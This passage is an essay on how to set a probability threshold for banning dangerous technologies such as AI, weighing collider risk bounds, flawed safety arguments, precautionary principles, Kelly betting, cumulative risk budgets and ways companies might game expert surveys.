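3. If humanity could otherwise last another billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time, each living a century, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives. This is 10 million times the number of people alive now, so the limit falls to 10^-22 a year.

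The last step depends on how much future lives count, which Kent admits is controversial. The earlier steps are also open to question, because Kent used the guidance's target of 1 in a million, while the word "must" in the guidance applied to 1 in 100,000. Using the second figure would give a limit ten times higher, but this difference hardly matters when Kent's result is a hundred million million times below 10%.

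Kent considers several objections to such strict limits. One is that they ignore benefits. He grants that collider research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that this chance need not be small compared with 10^-15. Another objection is based on the "asteroid test", which some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed. Under this test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from a giant asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent rejects the test, though he says many thoughtful people find it reasonable. He argues that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

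### When the safety argument is wrong

A very low probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of collider risks below 10^-40. The chance that such a calculation contains a mistake is far greater than 10^-40.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

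P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X given A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose that this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is again 1 in 1,000. The total is:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

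The total risk is one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so refining the report's calculation to give one in a trillion would barely change the total.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible errors into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out, as it did for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an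 explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. The CERN group's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of error overall.

The experts had missed a flaw in that argument. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe the worlds that had been destroyed. Their corrected bound was less than one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original, so correcting the flaw revealed no danger.

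Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's larger machine. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low and wanted more analysis before the machine started. CERN switched it on in 2008. Its safe operation since then is weak evidence about who was right, because it would almost certainly have run safely even if the risk of disaster had been 1 in 10,000.

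Mistakes can generally make a risk look too high as easily as too low, but when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be much further above that number than below it. The formula might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when nobody can suggest how an act could cause a disaster, not doing it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

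Independent safety arguments help because all of them would have to be wrong for a catastrophe to happen. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. They also argued that, even if such black holes did not evaporate, any kind that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The formula has two consequences for choosing a threshold. First, nobody could show that a technology with a plausible route to disaster meets Kent's limit of 10^-15 a year. Even if a safety argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flaw carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the resulting risk would be one in a billion, far above that limit. In practice, a limit that strict bans any technology for which experts can describe a credible route to extinction. Second, small chances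 of error barely matter near 10%. Ord and colleagues suggest that they might raise an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. People can at least apply a threshold of 10% or 1% with the judgement they have.

But the formula is also a problem for anyone who hopes to bring AI safely below the threshold. Suppose a company argues that its new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of extinction if it is, the real risk is about 1%. The 5% figure may be too low, because AI researchers lack the well-tested theory that the collider physicists had.

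### Bans without a number

Biologists have twice called a halt to research without putting a number on the risk. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from a human gut bacterium. Other scientists persuaded Berg not to put the result back into living bacteria, in case the bacteria escaped. In 1974 a committee he chaired asked for a moratorium on some experiments of this kind, and biologists observed it even though many disagreed. The following year a conference at Asilomar in California allowed most of the research to resume under strict guidelines but forbade the most dangerous experiments. According to AI Impacts, Berg later said that the committee had probably believed there was little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". He also thought they had overestimated the danger but had been sensible to be careful, since they had no data.

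The more recent case is mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Human immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal Science and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. Some of them had previously hoped to build mirror cells. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to set limits on research, including research on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make useful drugs.

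In the mirror-bacteria case, the scientists put the burden of proof on anybody who wanted to build the organism, so they did not need to agree on whether the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 30%. Salamon's ten-percent rule puts the burden on those who want to stop a technology, since it applies only once most experts have reached a high estimate. Who bears the burden of proof can therefore matter more than the threshold. The wide disagreement among AI researchers would be a reason to wait under the mirror-bacteria approach, but it prevents the ten-percent rule from applying.

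The comparison is limited because mirror bacteria were much easier to give up than a product already on sale. They were at least a decade away when the warning appeared, and no large industry depended on them.

### Ordinary safety limits and their units

Regulators set limits for lesser dangers, but they measure them in different ways. For nuclear reactors, a common American benchmark is a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious damage to the core per reactor per year. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors had this level of risk, there would be one such accident about every 25 years. Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone, so the benchmark doesn't measure the risk of death. In aviation, American guidance for large airliners limits the probability of any failure that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per hour of flight. This limit applies to each type of failure separately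 and does not cover pilot error, so the overall accident rate is higher.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) roughly estimates one serious accident per 10 million commercial flights, based on about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. He contrasts this with the American space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, whereas its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, which suggests that the engineers were much closer.

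These figures are per year, per flight hour, per flight and per launch, whereas the 10% is the chance that a technology ever kills everyone. Comparing them requires knowing how many years or flights are involved.

A 10% risk of extinction is also a 10% risk of death for every person on Earth. British guidance on radioactive waste allowed the most exposed people a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.08% over 80 years. The ten-percent line is 125 times higher, and this comparison doesn't account for extinction killing 8 billion people at once. A patient may reasonably accept a 10% risk of death in an operation, but only because the patient expects to benefit and has a choice.

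### Worse outcomes, lower limits

Price mainly argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this when they treat many cases of chest pain as possible heart attacks, because sending home someone who is having one is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts, by contrast, risk acquitting guilty people because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse error. Price complains that a 2023 editorial in Nature dismissed fears of extinction from AI without nearly the certainty that doing so would require.

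Price suggests the aviation figure of 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI system that threatens the species. His own principle implies a far lower limit. If a typical serious accident kills 100 people, one accident per 10 million flights comes to 0.00001 expected deaths per flight. For a population of 8 billion, an extinction risk of about one in 800 trillion gives the same number of expected deaths. This is close to Kent's figure of 10^-15, although Kent's is per year and this one is per flight.

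Price's principle cannot supply a threshold by itself, because it orders the limits without fixing any of them. It is also mainly about when to take a danger seriously, which requires a much lower probability than banning something does. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction may justify a large research programme without justifying a prohibition. Price also considers the objection that the principle would let anybody stop any project by alleging a large enough disaster. He thinks this objection is fair for tiny probabilities, where policymakers have to rely on experts to sort serious warnings from silly ones, but irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny".

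In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) want AI developers to proceed slowly until existential risk is negligible, "e.g., under 0.001% per century". This is 1 in 100,000 per century, or about 1 in 10 million a year, the same figure as Price's but with a different unit. They reject the comparison with a new drug, whose side effects harm only some people, because extinction would affect everyone and be permanent.

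They do not derive the figure, and the "e.g." suggests that they meant it as an illustration. Besides being lower than Salamon's threshold, it is stricter because it covers permanent dystopias as well as extinction and applies to a whole century of AI development, so companies could not use the full allowance again for each new model. It is still generous by Kent's standards, since in a world of 8 billion people it allows up to 80,000 expected deaths per century from extinction.

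The highest limit AI Impacts found came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that he might accept a risk as high as 2% if humanity would learn the answers to all its greatest questions in return.

| Limit or bound | Probability of extinction | Period or event | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | One project | 7,000 |
| The CERN group's bound for RHIC | 2 in 100 million | Ten years | 120 |
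| Kent's limit, counting only people alive now | 1 in a million billion | One year | 0.000006 |
| Proposed negligible level for AI | 1 in 100,000 | One century | 80,000 |
| Aaronson's possible limit for AI | 2% | Not specified | 160 million |
| The ten-percent line | 10% | Not specified | 800 million |

The deaths use the world population at the time of each limit.

### What could justify 10%?

None of these precedents supports 10% as an estimate of how much risk is tolerable. The best argument for 10% is that people with very different values might all agree that any higher risk is too much. Kent and Hendrycks would regard a 10% risk as outrageous, Compton apparently would not have accepted it to defeat Hitler, and Aaronson's limit is 2% even with an enormous reward. They could all support a ban above 10% without settling how much future generations count or whether expected deaths are the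 right measure. Similarly, in criminal law, people who disagree about whether a road's speed limit should be 50 or 70 can still agree to prosecute someone who drives on it at 150.

This argument fits Salamon's essay, though she does not make it. She is looking for rules that people can support without ignoring anything else they care about. The number also fits the "double-digit chances" of extinction that she cites from leading researchers, since double digits begin at 10%.

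Not everyone agrees, however. Hendrycks and colleagues describe military leaders who might rationally accept a 10% chance of extinction if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient also implies that a risk above 10% could be worth taking if the patient would otherwise die soon. Economic models vary too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the cutoff for a one-off extinction risk at just 0.28% under baseline assumptions, but other assumptions about whose lives count can give much higher cutoffs. The defence therefore works for people who see the technology as optional, but not for those who believe that going without it would be nearly as deadly as building it. Supporters of a ban most need to persuade the second group.

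Even among those who agree, the argument cannot justify a line at 10% rather than 5%, because everybody in the table would accept 5% too. A lower line would cover more of the dangerous projects but lose some supporters, and a higher one would do the reverse, so the right line depends partly on whose support a ban needs. A line at one in a million would apply to AI if most researchers meant the answers they gave, but regulators would have to rely on the accuracy of very small numbers. At 1%, people could still give meaningful estimates and nearly all of the precedents would support a ban, so the case for 10% over 1% is mostly political.

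To win wide agreement, the rule leaves out many risks that most of its supporters would refuse. A 5% chance of extinction is 5,000 times what Hendrycks and colleagues would allow in a century, yet the rule does not forbid it. People may also come to treat a published limit as a target. The first Brookhaven report shows how easily this could happen, since a panel of distinguished physicists with no agreed limit to compare against was comfortable with a bound of 1 in 10,000. If governments adopted 10% as their only official number, a company with an estimate of 8% could present it as a good result. Supporters could reduce this danger by describing 10% as the point where argument about benefits should normally stop, and by asking for a much lower limit, or a burden of proof like the one for mirror bacteria, before anyone gives permission to build.

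## Fixed rule or case-by-case calculation

A threshold rule will sometimes give a worse answer than a careful and honest calculation, wherever the threshold is set. The ten-percent rule treats a 12% risk and a 90% risk alike and ignores a technology's possible benefits. A regulator could instead estimate the risks and benefits of each technology, and allow it if building it has a higher expected value than going without it.

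Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, defends this approach with an example of two new pesticides, each tested in a single early study. The results suggest that pesticide A very probably causes cancer and show no sign that B does. A regulator who assumes the worst whenever evidence is incomplete has to restrict both equally. Tomasik would rather give A a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and B a 0.4 chance. These numbers are rough, but assuming the worst means giving both a probability of 1, which is even more arbitrary.

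Calculation does not always favour going ahead. Tomasik thinks it favours a slow approach to technologies unlike anything people have built before, such as molecular nanotechnology. If the technology works, people can use it for billions of years, so there is no hurry, while a failure could do permanent damage. People who expect to die during the delay may disagree that there is no hurry. Either a rule or a calculation can be cautious or bold, and someone who calculates could be stricter than Salamon and reject a technology at a 3% risk.

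### Why fix the answer in advance

To calculate whether a dangerous technology is worth building, somebody has to estimate the chance of disaster, the number of lives the technology could save, the value of future generations and the harm from waiting. A company that expects to earn billions from the technology has a reason to lean toward building it in every estimate, and its staff may do so without lying.

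*Ethical Design Patterns*, by Salamon, describes how people can struggle to see evidence against themselves. In the 1840s, about 7% of mothers who gave birth under certain doctors in Vienna died. Ignaz Semmelweis had strong data showing that far fewer would die if doctors washed their hands in a chlorinated solution. Sceptics could have tried this for a month and counted the deaths, but the hospital fired him. His claim was easier to dismiss because germ theory did not yet exist. Salamon guesses that people also struggled to accept that respected doctors had been killing their patients.

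Salamon sees a milder version of the problem around AI. People who take money or computing power from AI companies avoid doing things that would annoy those companies, such as arguing for a pause. Others politely take those people's arguments at face value, and assume that an idea must be wrong if many senior people dismiss it. Salamon thinks each habit is useful on average, but that together they have sometimes led her and others to believe false things. One of her readers pointed to research on how the tobacco and lead industries spent money to create doubt about the harm they caused.

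A fixed rule gives a company fewer ways to influence the decision than a case-by-case calculation does. Under the ten-percent rule, nobody gains by exaggerating the benefits, because they do not affect the decision. But a company can then direct all its pressure at the experts' risk estimates. If the count of experts is close, persuading a few of them to lower their estimates from 11% to 9% changes the outcome, and the company knows in advance how far the estimates must fall. The rule therefore works best when the company neither pays nor chooses the experts, a condition Salamon's wording does not include.

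A short rule also lets people act together without agreeing on the reasons. Salamon's model is the campaign by Mothers Against Drunk Driving, an American group. Before the campaign, she writes, asking a drunk friend for the car keys was more of a personal power struggle. The group spread phrases such as "designated driver", which also suggested another way to get home. Laws punished drunk drivers and sometimes held bartenders responsible. A host, a bartender and a police officer could then all respond to a drunk driver the same way.

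A limit on extinction risk could do the same for legislators, investors and foreign governments. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can see that a technology carries an 11% risk the way a host can see that a guest is drunk.

Salamon's broadest argument is that people who directly pursue the best outcome in matters involving large groups often achieve the opposite. She compares society to software. Programmers cannot build a large application out of "spaghetti code", which is so tangled that nobody can predict the effect of a change, so they use design patterns, which are standard ways of organising a program. Salamon thinks ethical heuristics serve a similar purpose. Someone who wants tea can buy it and count on having it, because property rules keep that plan from interfering with anybody else's. Political assassinations, price controls and well-funded campaigns to manipulate the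 public have no such protection, and she thinks they can easily backfire.

This argument supports old, tested rules better than it supports a new one. Banning a technology means trying to steer a very large group of people, and Salamon lists efforts to reduce the danger from AI among the actions that seem to have backfired fairly often. One reader dismissed her essay as a list of just-so stories supporting rules she already liked. A more sympathetic reader, who selected the essay for wider attention on the forum, agreed that it does little to prove that her examples turned out as they did because of heuristics rather than other factors.

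### Bets that allow no recovery

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Scott Alexander gives a different reason for treating extinction separately. He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet once a day on a coin toss and guesses right 75% of the time. Each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. Each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average, so staking everything every day gives the highest average result, about $7,600 after five days. But by then the gambler has a 76% chance of having lost everything. After 50 days, the chance of having any money left is less than one in a million.

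The Kelly criterion, a formula used in finance, gives the share of the money to stake for the fastest long-run growth. For a share f, the growth rate per bet in Alexander's example is:

g(f) = 0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The rate is highest when f is one half, and the money then grows by about 14% a day in the long run. As f approaches 1, the last term falls without limit, because one loss would leave the gambler with nothing to bet.

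Alexander's lesson is "even if you know a really good bet, don't bet everything at once." He thinks science and technology are very good bets. Society mostly recovered from leaded gasoline, thalidomide (a morning-sickness drug that caused birth defects) and many plane crashes, and the gains from other inventions far outweighed these losses. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a handful of people may die in accidents while everyone else becomes richer. But if each of the ten technologies has an even chance of killing everyone, humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

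The Kelly criterion does not show that expected utility theory is wrong. A gambler who valued every extra dollar equally should stake everything each day. The formula suits someone who cares about long-run growth, or whose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. The same concern about ruin applies to extinction because an extinct species cannot make any later bets, however good. A complete calculation would count those missed opportunities as part of the loss, so the ruin argument is partly a warning against incomplete calculations.

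The argument also doesn't set a threshold. Taken literally, it forbids staking everything unless success is certain. Alexander does not go that far. He gives the first vaccination a 0.000000001% chance of having created a germ that killed everybody, and he does not think people should have refused it. He also finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries to create AI and dies of something else a century or two later. The argument is most convincing against taking large risks of extinction one after another, and a rule that examines one technology at a time is badly suited to stopping that.

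### Precautionary principles and their faults

Governments already have rules for uncertain dangers, called precautionary principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, tells states not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

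Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe the philosopher Neil Manson's analysis of such principles. Manson found that every version names a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether the activity would cause it, and a remedy. Changing these parts produces different principles, including one Manson called the "catastrophe principle", which requires only that a catastrophe be possible. The ten-percent rule has the same structure:

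| Principle | Damage | Knowledge required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty | Do not use uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | Incomplete evidence of cause and effect | Take precautions |
| Catastrophe principle | A catastrophe | A bare possibility | Do not do it |
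| Ten-percent rule | The death of everyone | Most experts put the chance above 10% | Stop companies building it |

Manson objects to the catastrophe principle on the grounds that precautions might also cause a catastrophe. A ban on a new technology could, for all anyone knows, prevent a discovery that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. The principle then forbids both the technology and the ban. Turner and Hartzell compare this objection to a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The reply is that God might instead punish people for believing out of fear, so the mere possibility of punishment counts against belief as much as for it.

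In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more broadly that strong precautionary principles give no guidance, because regulation and inaction both create risks. He argues that people feel guided by the principle only because they notice some of those risks and overlook others. Nuclear power is a plausible example. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Alexander accepts Scott Aaronson's argument that activists who feared meltdowns made the world more dependent on fossil fuels, and adds that the resulting pollution kills tens of thousands of people a year.

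A probability threshold removes Manson's contradiction in almost every real case, because a mere possibility no longer triggers a ban. The narrow definition of damage also helps. A meltdown at a power station could not kill everyone, so the ten-percent rule would never have applied to civilian nuclear power.

Sunstein's complaint still applies, because the rule limits the risk of building a technology but not the risk of refusing to build it. Suppose most experts estimate a 12% chance of extinction if companies build something and a 15% chance if they don't. The ten-percent rule would forbid building it, even though refusing is more dangerous. Applying the 10% limit to both options would forbid both and recreate Manson's contradiction. A supporter could add that the rule applies only when refusing is safer than building, but regulators would then have to compare the risks in every case.

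Turner and Hartzell point out that a precautionary principle is meant for cases where evidence is scarce, but the more evidence it requires, the less it can help in those cases. A threshold also makes this problem worse. The ten-percent rule requires so much evidence that it does not apply if half of the experts put the risk at 40% and the other half cannot give a number.

### A narrower form of precaution

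The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version of precaution in 2006 that does not depend on a stated probability. It uses the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option with the best worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why nobody should follow maximin everywhere. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the option with the worst case of 6, even if the result of 15 is 99% likely. Gardiner, who borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, would use maximin only under four conditions:

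1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic threats.

Buying insurance fits these conditions, and Gardiner thinks climate change does too. A technology that might kill everyone easily meets the requirement of an unacceptable outcome, but the requirement about gains is harder to meet. A technology with trivial benefits would meet it, while one that might cure most diseases would not, at least according to people who have those diseases. Gardiner's version therefore takes some account of benefits, which the ten-percent rule ignores.

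The two rules also apply in nearly opposite circumstances. Gardiner's is for cases where probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, while Salamon's has no effect until most experts put the risk above 10%. A regulator could use the ten-percent rule when experts can give reasonably trustworthy numbers and Gardiner's when they can't. *Precautionary Principles* also describes a rule called minimax regret, which gives more weight to benefits. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Suppose a successful technology would add value G and extinction would destroy value L. Refusing a technology that would have worked then has a regret of G, and building one that kills everyone has a regret of L. Minimax regret selects the choice with the smaller maximum regret, so it forbids building whenever L is greater than G. Like maximin,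 it ignores how likely each outcome is, so it would give the same answer at a risk of one in a billion as at 50%.

Some critics doubt that any one formula can work. *There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the main cases, and favours a collection of practices drawn from navigation.

### Problems with any fixed number

Turner and Hartzell suspect that more precise precautionary principles are more open to decisive objections. The ten-percent rule is unusually precise, and the number itself causes several problems.

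The simplest objection is that the rule draws a sharp line between a 9.9% risk and a 10.1% risk. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney imagines someone who has tickets to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. It would be strange if going to the game were fine with a 27% chance that the promise was real but forbidden at 28%.

Lawmakers often set fixed limits without believing that the danger jumps at that point. Most American states make it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. A driver at 0.079% is about as dangerous as one at 0.081%, but police and courts can measure and enforce a fixed limit. This defence of a fixed limit is weaker for extinction, because no instrument can distinguish a 9.9% risk from a 10.1% risk. A regulator could make the exact limit matter less by requiring outside review at 3%, for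 example, and increasingly strong evidence of safety as the estimated risk rises.

Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance instead of choosing one. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If p is the chance that you really promised to paint, then painting has probability p of turning out at least as well as an enjoyable game, while going to the game has probability 1 − p. Painting therefore dominates once p reaches 50%. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the home team loses and spoils the afternoon, the threshold falls to 40%.

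This shows that a threshold need not be arbitrary, but it does not help the ten-percent rule. Tarsney's thresholds are much higher than 10%, and Tarsney admits that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. The derivation also treats keeping a promise as better than any game. Refusing a deadly technology leaves the world as it was, which is worse than the world a successful technology would create. Refusal therefore does not dominate building at any risk below 100%, unless the refusal itself counts as better than any benefit.

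The risks from separate approvals also accumulate, as with the repeated releases in Häggström's example. Seven technologies with independent risks of 9% all pass the test but carry a combined risk of about 48% (1 − 0.91^7). If the risks are not independent, the total can range from 9%, when all seven would fail in the same circumstances, to 63%, when no two could fail in the same future. Any answer to this problem has to consider the technologies together, but the rule as worded considers each one separately.

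A company can exploit the same arithmetic by splitting one project into stages. Suppose there are three stages, each with a 7% risk. Each stage passes alone, but the whole project carries a risk of 1 − 0.93^3, or about 20%. Regulators can prevent this by counting the combined risk of all remaining stages whenever the company asks to continue. That risk is 20% at the start and still 14% after the first stage, so the project does not pass. This need not discourage step-by-step testing, as long as the early steps are safe and the company learns something from them about the later ones.

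Someone can also stay under a fixed limit by splitting the danger instead of the project. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who must never kill civilians but may ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile did, it would hit a building with 100 people inside. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, containing 99 and 101 people, with a 0.2% chance of hitting each. Boris must not test his missile, but Doris may ignore both possibilities and test hers, though her test is just as dangerous.

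Barrington criticises theories that tell people to ignore very unlikely events, but a survey about extinction could go wrong in the same way. If experts see a 6% chance that a technology kills everyone through an engineered disease and a separate 6% chance that it does so through machines humans can't control, neither answer is above 10%, but the total is nearly 12%. This is easier to fix than Doris's case because every route leads to the same outcome, so the survey only has to ask for the chance that the technology kills everyone by any route.

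Finally, the ten-percent rule does not block a useless technology with a 9% risk. Since the rule does not make such a risk acceptable, regulators could still weigh risks against benefits below 10%, and they would then reject a useless technology at almost any risk. But those decisions would again depend on all the estimates that interested parties can bend.

### Two acceptable risks that are unacceptable together

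Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against moral theories that set a fixed limit and weigh consequences below it. In their example, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are coming down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The bystander ought to kill a skier who is deliberately trying to murder people but must never kill one who is endangering them innocently, and cannot tell which kind either skier is.

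Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. Taken separately, the bystander ought to shoot each skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91^2, or about 17%, so the bystander ought not to shoot both. This violates the seemingly obvious principle that someone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both.

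Huemer (2010) states the principle more carefully in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one act changes the effect of the other. In Huemer's example, cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb, but cutting both sets it off. This exclusion does not cover two useful technologies with separate 9% risks, because each passes the ten-percent rule whatever happens to the other. Yet a single project containing both would fail the rule.

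Huemer argues that the alternatives to a threshold are worse for anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions. Banning every act with any chance of being forbidden would rule out nearly everything, while banning only acts certain to be forbidden would rule out almost nothing.

One way to defend a threshold is to apply it to each person separately. Courts punish some innocent people every year, but the risk to any particular innocent person is small. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who can end a just war in one of several ways. Shooting the enemy leader's brother carries a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person. Destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, will certainly kill a million people, but each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. A 10% limit per person forbids the shot but allows the destruction of the city. Huemer also points out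 that the defence fails when two acts put the same person at risk. This is always the case with extinction, because every technology that might kill everyone threatens the same people.

Tarsney would judge each choice separately. On this view, if shooting each skier is right, then shooting both is right, whatever the combined risk. Tarsney accepts the awkward consequence that a bystander who could kill both skiers only with a single bullet would have to let them go, while one who could also shoot them separately would be free to use the single bullet. The equivalent for technologies would be to forbid a company from releasing two products together unless it could also sell them separately. With enough separate choices, the total risk of extinction could approach 100% without anyone breaking the rule.

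Huemer prefers to give up absolute prohibitions. If the certainty of a terrible result is a reason of weight W against an act, a probability p of that result is a reason of weight p × W, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. This also removes the sharp line, since the objection to a 10.1% risk is only slightly stronger than the objection to a 9.9% risk. But it means returning to calculation, with a heavy weight on extinction. Salamon's rule already allows exceptions, so Jackson and Smith's argument is weaker against it than against a rule with none. The drawback is that a company can then argue that its own product deserves an exception.

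### A cumulative risk budget

Another response is to limit the total. Under a cumulative risk budget of 10%, regulators would approve technologies only while the chance of surviving all of them stayed at 90% or more:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) ≥ 0.9

Here p₁ to pₙ are the extinction risks of the approved technologies, assuming these risks are independent. Seven equally risky technologies could then each carry a risk of about 1.5%. If regulators approved one at 9%, the others combined could carry only about 1.1%.

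Huemer considers a limit of this kind on series of acts and rejects it with an example from criminal trials. Even if courts convict people only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit, over millions of trials they will almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the limit would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. If each jury had to count the risks that all other juries had taken, the standard of proof would rise towards certainty. If each jury counted only the risks it had taken itself, one might convict at a 95% probability of guilt while another needed 99% because it had already taken a risk in an earlier case. Tarsney likewise finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, simply because the second person has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

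These objections are much weaker for extinction. Wrongful convictions harm different people, and a society can survive many of them, whereas extinction can happen only once, and it makes no difference to the victims which company caused it. A company that applies when the risk budget is nearly used up may feel unfairly treated, but approving its product would still raise the danger to everyone. Safety rules for radiation workers similarly limit the total dose a worker receives over a period, whichever task it came from.

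If companies could claim shares of a risk budget in the order they applied, a useless technology with a 9% risk could take most of the allowance before a valuable one arrived. Regulators could instead give shares to the most beneficial projects, but they would then have to calculate benefits. The total would still be fixed, so a company that exaggerated its benefits could win a larger share without increasing the total risk allowed.

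The budget also needs to cover a fixed period, because a permanent one would leave less and less room for later generations. If a new allowance of 10% began every century and people used all of it, the chance of extinction within a thousand years would be 65%. Regulators would also have to decide how to count old technologies. A past danger, such as the first nuclear test, can no longer kill anyone, so there is no reason to keep counting it. A stockpile of weapons that might still be used should count for as long as it exists.

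### Signs of gaming and misuse

Outsiders can check for several of these problems. One sign of gaming is that the assessment narrows. A company might first ask experts about its whole programme and then, after a bad result, ask only about the next model, the next year or one route to disaster. Outsiders can add the pieces back together to see whether the risk has fallen or the company has only divided it.

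Many people round their estimates to 10%, so a cluster of answers there is normal. A cluster at 9%, with hardly any answers at 11% or 12%, would suggest that experts were choosing numbers to influence the verdict. It would be equally suspicious if the organisers replaced part of the panel or reworded the question after a first count went against them. Publishing the question and the list of experts before anyone answers would make both changes easy to notice.

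Opponents of a technology can misuse the rule too. They might apply it to something that could kill many people but not everyone, or rely on one alarming estimate when most experts disagree. They might also ignore the risks of a successful ban, a habit Sunstein criticises. A regulator could guard against this by asking the same experts to estimate the chance of extinction with and without the technology.

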